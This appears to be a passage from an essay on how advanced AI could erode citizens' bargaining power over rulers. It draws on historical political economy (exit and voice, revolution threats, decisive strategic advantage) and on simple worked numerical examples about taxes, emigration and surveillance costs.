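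States would probably copy successful rivals in AI too. If governments that sought consent built more data centres and better weapons, as Britain once built a better navy with Parliament's help, other governments would start to seek consent. But if a state that had replaced its soldiers and officials with AI started to win, others would replace theirs, as *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts.

Suppose a ruler has to spend 100 million crowns a year to keep up with a rival. The automated companies he controls bring in 80 million, so the other 20 million has to come from citizens, who can ask for something in return. He could ignore them if the rival collapsed and he needed only 40 million, or if further automation raised the companies' income to 120 million while the rival stayed as dangerous as before. Rivalry helps citizens only while they supply something he cannot get from machines, and it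 gives him a strong reason to look for machines that can supply it.

### When one actor has a decisive lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. A temporary monopoly does not necessarily give its holder that advantage. From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon in August 1949, the United States was the only country that had them. It had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet programme.

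A lead in AI might be harder to close because, as Korinek and Vipra argue, a better model can speed up work on the next one. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months, which is a small gap at the pace of 2025. If the leader's AI made its research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Followers could still steal the model or copy its methods, and the leader might run short of chips for experiments. The leader would also have to use its better model to build weapons or take control of other people's machines before the lead gave it power over other states.

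In Scheidel's account of empires, an emperor who had no serious rivals and already held most of the people and wealth within reach had little to gain from further conquest, so he concentrated on keeping what he had. He left local elites in charge of distant provinces and took fairly little from them. A hegemon with AI would face just as little foreign pressure but might not need local elites, because machines could govern the provinces directly. His subjects might pay low taxes and still have no say in how they were governed.

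A world with several AI powers would be less likely to fall under a single ruler. Koyama notes that the Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon each met a coordinated response when they tried to dominate Europe. States that shared information and chips could respond similarly to whoever led in AI, provided they noticed the danger in time. But as Amodei warns, a balance between states would not protect people from their own governments.

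The cost of AI could also reduce the number of rivals. Koyama describes how the rich city-states of ancient Greece and medieval Italy attracted predatory neighbours and eventually could not afford the fixed costs of defence. If staying near the frontier of AI keeps getting more expensive, middle-sized countries may have to join a larger power's alliance on its terms.

### Why leaving restrains a government

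Scheidel writes that Europe's competing states "offered exit options to minorities, dissidents, and material and human capital", in a passage the Cato Institute quotes. The economist Albert Hirschman had already analysed how such options affect governments. He called leaving a state "exit" and complaining in the hope of changing it "voice". *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman 1978) starts with societies that had no state. Among the Nambikuara of Brazil, families who disliked a chief joined another band, so no chief could gain much power.

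European states mostly stopped regions from breaking away, but trade then created a form of wealth that its owners could move abroad. Montesquieu thought the bill of exchange, a written order that let merchants transfer money abroad, had forced kings to govern more wisely because they could no longer find and seize merchants' money. Adam Smith saw that such wealth was also harder to tax than land because its owners could take it elsewhere, and Bates and Lien later built a similar idea into their model.

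Dincecco and Wang (2018) build a model from these ideas. A ruler who needs money for defence decides whether to take it by force or bargain for it. The elites can leave, accept his decision or demand political rights. If they demand rights, he grants or refuses them, and after a refusal the elites choose again whether to leave. When leaving would make them better off than staying, he gives way if:

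Value of keeping the elites > cost of sharing power with them.

Suppose sharing power would cost the ruler 20 million crowns.

| | Elites can leave | Elites cannot leave |
|---|---|---|
| **He loses 50 million if they go** | He grants the rights | He refuses, and they stay |
| **He would lose 5 million if they went** | He refuses, and they leave | He refuses, and they stay |

Merchants in western Europe could often leave, and their rulers would have been worse off without them. Chinese landowners could not easily escape an empire that stretched from the steppe to the South China Sea. If AI did most of a country's work, its people might be as free to leave as those merchants were, but the ruler would lose too little from their departure to care.

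Rulers who needed people sometimes blocked them from leaving. After the Black Death, feudal lords in eastern Europe placed new limits on movement. In parts of Africa where land was plentiful and people were scarce, rulers fought wars to capture slaves.

Hirschman compares two governments that feared losing their populations. In the late 1950s about 15 in every 1,000 Irish people emigrated each year, and in 1958 the government adopted an economic plan to give them reasons to stay. Emigration fell in the 1960s, though Hirschman is unsure how much of this was due to the plan and how much to a weaker British economy. East Germany instead built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Both governments acted because they needed their people, so a ruler who did not need them would have no reason to improve the country or build a wall.

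Venezuela comes closer to that situation. More than 7 million people left in the decade to 2024, and Nicolás Maduro, whose government depended largely on oil revenue, stayed in office throughout. The loss of oil engineers hurt him because it contributed to a collapse in production. Specialists who can leave may keep their influence over a ruler longer than anyone else.

Emigration can even help a ruler, since the people who leave are often those most likely to oppose him. Hirschman cites a study of Italy before the First World War in which areas with more emigration had fewer socialist votes. Many authoritarian governments have deported their critics for the same reason. If AI made a population economically unnecessary, a ruler would lose almost nothing by letting his opponents go. Those who left would be safer if another country took them in, but the people who stayed would have lost their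 leaders.

### What an AI company can take with it

A data centre's building and grid connection cannot be moved, but its chips can, at least in principle. The 20,000-chip cluster that Sastry and colleagues describe has 2,500 machines weighing about 330 tonnes in total. A few cargo aircraft could carry them, but police could stop the machines at the data centre's gate. A model's weights are more like Montesquieu's invisible wealth, because the owner can copy them to another country in hours.

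An owner can also leave slowly by not buying replacements. If chips last five years and a fifth wear out each year, a company that stops investing will have 40% of its original chips left after three years. A government that depended on the site would feel the loss well before the last chips wore out. It could seize the remaining chips, but other companies would then be less willing to build there.

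These threats work best against small countries. Hirschman argues that owners of capital in the largest countries often have nowhere better to go, so they try to influence policy instead. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, and the US government can restrict exports of chips, so an American AI company is more likely to lobby in Washington than to move. A small country that hosts one foreign data centre has to worry more about losing it.

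A company's ability to leave does not necessarily protect anyone else. In their later chapter on state capacity, Dincecco and Wang report that foreign investors threatened to leave China to press its government to commit partly to the rule of law. The investors wanted fair treatment in business disputes, and China remained a one-party state. Hirschman notes that capital now often flees when a government plans to tax the rich or share wealth more equally. An AI company could threaten to leave whether a dictator wanted to confiscate its servers or a parliament wanted to tax its profits.

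### Promises made under temporary pressure

In June 1381 rebels from Kent and Essex entered London, and the fourteen-year-old Richard II promised to end serfdom and issued charters confirming the promise. The rebels began to go home, and within three weeks he revoked the charters.

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain why such promises fail. Ordinary people can seriously threaten a government only at certain times, such as after a lost war or during an economic crisis. A ruler who expects the threat to pass has good reason to promise lower taxes now and raise them again later. The people know this, so they demand a lasting change in who makes decisions, because a vote gives them influence even when they pose no threat.

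Suppose a successful revolt would be worth 20 crowns a year to each citizen. In any year when a revolt is possible, the ruler can prevent it by paying each of them up to 50 crowns. In other years he pays nothing. If revolt is possible in half of all years, he can give them an average of 25 crowns a year, so they have no reason to rebel. If it is possible in only one year in ten, he can give them an average of only 5. That is less than a revolt is worth, and he cannot credibly promise more, so he has to share power or fight. People who can rarely revolt can therefore win more lasting rights than people who often can, if they use the opportunity when it comes.

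Workers may have one last chance to make such a threat before machines replace them. A pay rise or a promised dividend would last only as long as the government wanted to pay it. Political rights would last longer, but only if the machines that replaced soldiers and officials obeyed the courts and the legislature. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites can also overthrow democracy in a coup, so even democratic institutions need someone able to defend them.

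One of Acemoglu and Robinson's leading examples is Britain, where Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 under the threat of unrest. Hirschman speculates that governments in nineteenth-century Europe extended voting rights for nearly the opposite reason, because they felt safe enough to do so after many discontented people had emigrated to America. Britain's reforms followed periods of agitation, so the threat of unrest seems the better explanation there. But governments may also make concessions when they feel secure, as Hirschman suggests.

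Bargains can hold without formal institutions if both sides expect to need each other again. The expected number of further years in which they will do so is:

Expected further years = p ÷ (1 − p).

Suppose a ruler gains 10 million crowns a year from dealing with a supplier, and could gain 60 million by cheating it once. If the chance each year that he will still need the supplier the following year is 95%, he can expect 19 more years of business, worth 190 million, so he keeps his word. If AI changes so quickly that the chance is 50%, he can expect one more year, worth 10 million, so he cheats. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers the possibility that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Few suppliers could expect to remain indispensable through such a period.

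In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that to stay free, a society has to grow stronger along with its state. They call this the "red queen effect", after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in place. Society would find it hard to keep up with a state that could add a million AI officials in a year, although journalists, courts and unions could use AI too.

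### What a three-year delay would buy

A ruler who cannot afford a system today may be able to afford it later, because prices fall. If the price falls at a steady rate and his budget stays the same, he has to wait:

Delay in years = log(cost ÷ budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in price).

Suppose watching everyone in a country would cost 27 times the ruler's budget. If the price falls by two-thirds each year, he will have to wait three years to watch everyone, but he can start watching part of the population immediately.

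| Time from now | People he can afford to watch | What others might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 million | Discovered the plan |
| 1 year | 3 million | Challenged it in court and proposed a law against it |
| 2 years | 9 million | Fought an election over it |
| 3 years | 27 million | Passed the law and trained inspectors |

He can already watch a million people, which is more than enough to cover every judge, journalist and opposition politician. The delay protects most citizens from surveillance for a while, but it protects the people who would have to organise the response much less.

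Some responses also take longer than three years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production in late 2024. By contrast, Elon Musk's xAI says it built its first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, in 122 days in 2024. But Americans elect a new House of Representatives every two years, so any three-year delay would include at least one election in which voters could change who controls federal spending, as long as the ruler allowed it to take place.

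Opponents lose bargaining power by waiting. If machines took over a third of the remaining human work each year, after three years people would be doing only about 30% of the work they do now, and a strike would do much less damage. Opponents would do better to use the first year to secure control over how the government uses the machines than to hope for a stronger position later.

The effect of a delay also depends on who is delayed. If high prices held back everyone, courts and opposition groups would have to wait for their own AI too. If a supplier refused only the ruler, his rivals could use the three years to catch up or overtake him. If the cost held back only his rivals, it would lengthen his lead.

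AI has recently improved so fast that three years has made a large difference. In about that time, METR's time horizon for the best models grew from minutes to at least 16 hours, though METR's tests do not show how soon AI could run a police force or a power station.

Forecasters disagree widely about that. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI surpassing people at nearly everything by the end of 2027. In the same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that organisations would take decades to adopt AI fully, as they had with electricity. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the answer depended heavily on the question. Their combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116.

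Another three years will make little difference if the slower forecasts are right and institutions have decades to adapt, but could be most of the time they have if the faster forecasts are right. However, faster progress would probably also shorten the delay. If the price in the example fell tenfold each year instead of threefold, the ruler could watch the whole country after about 17 months.
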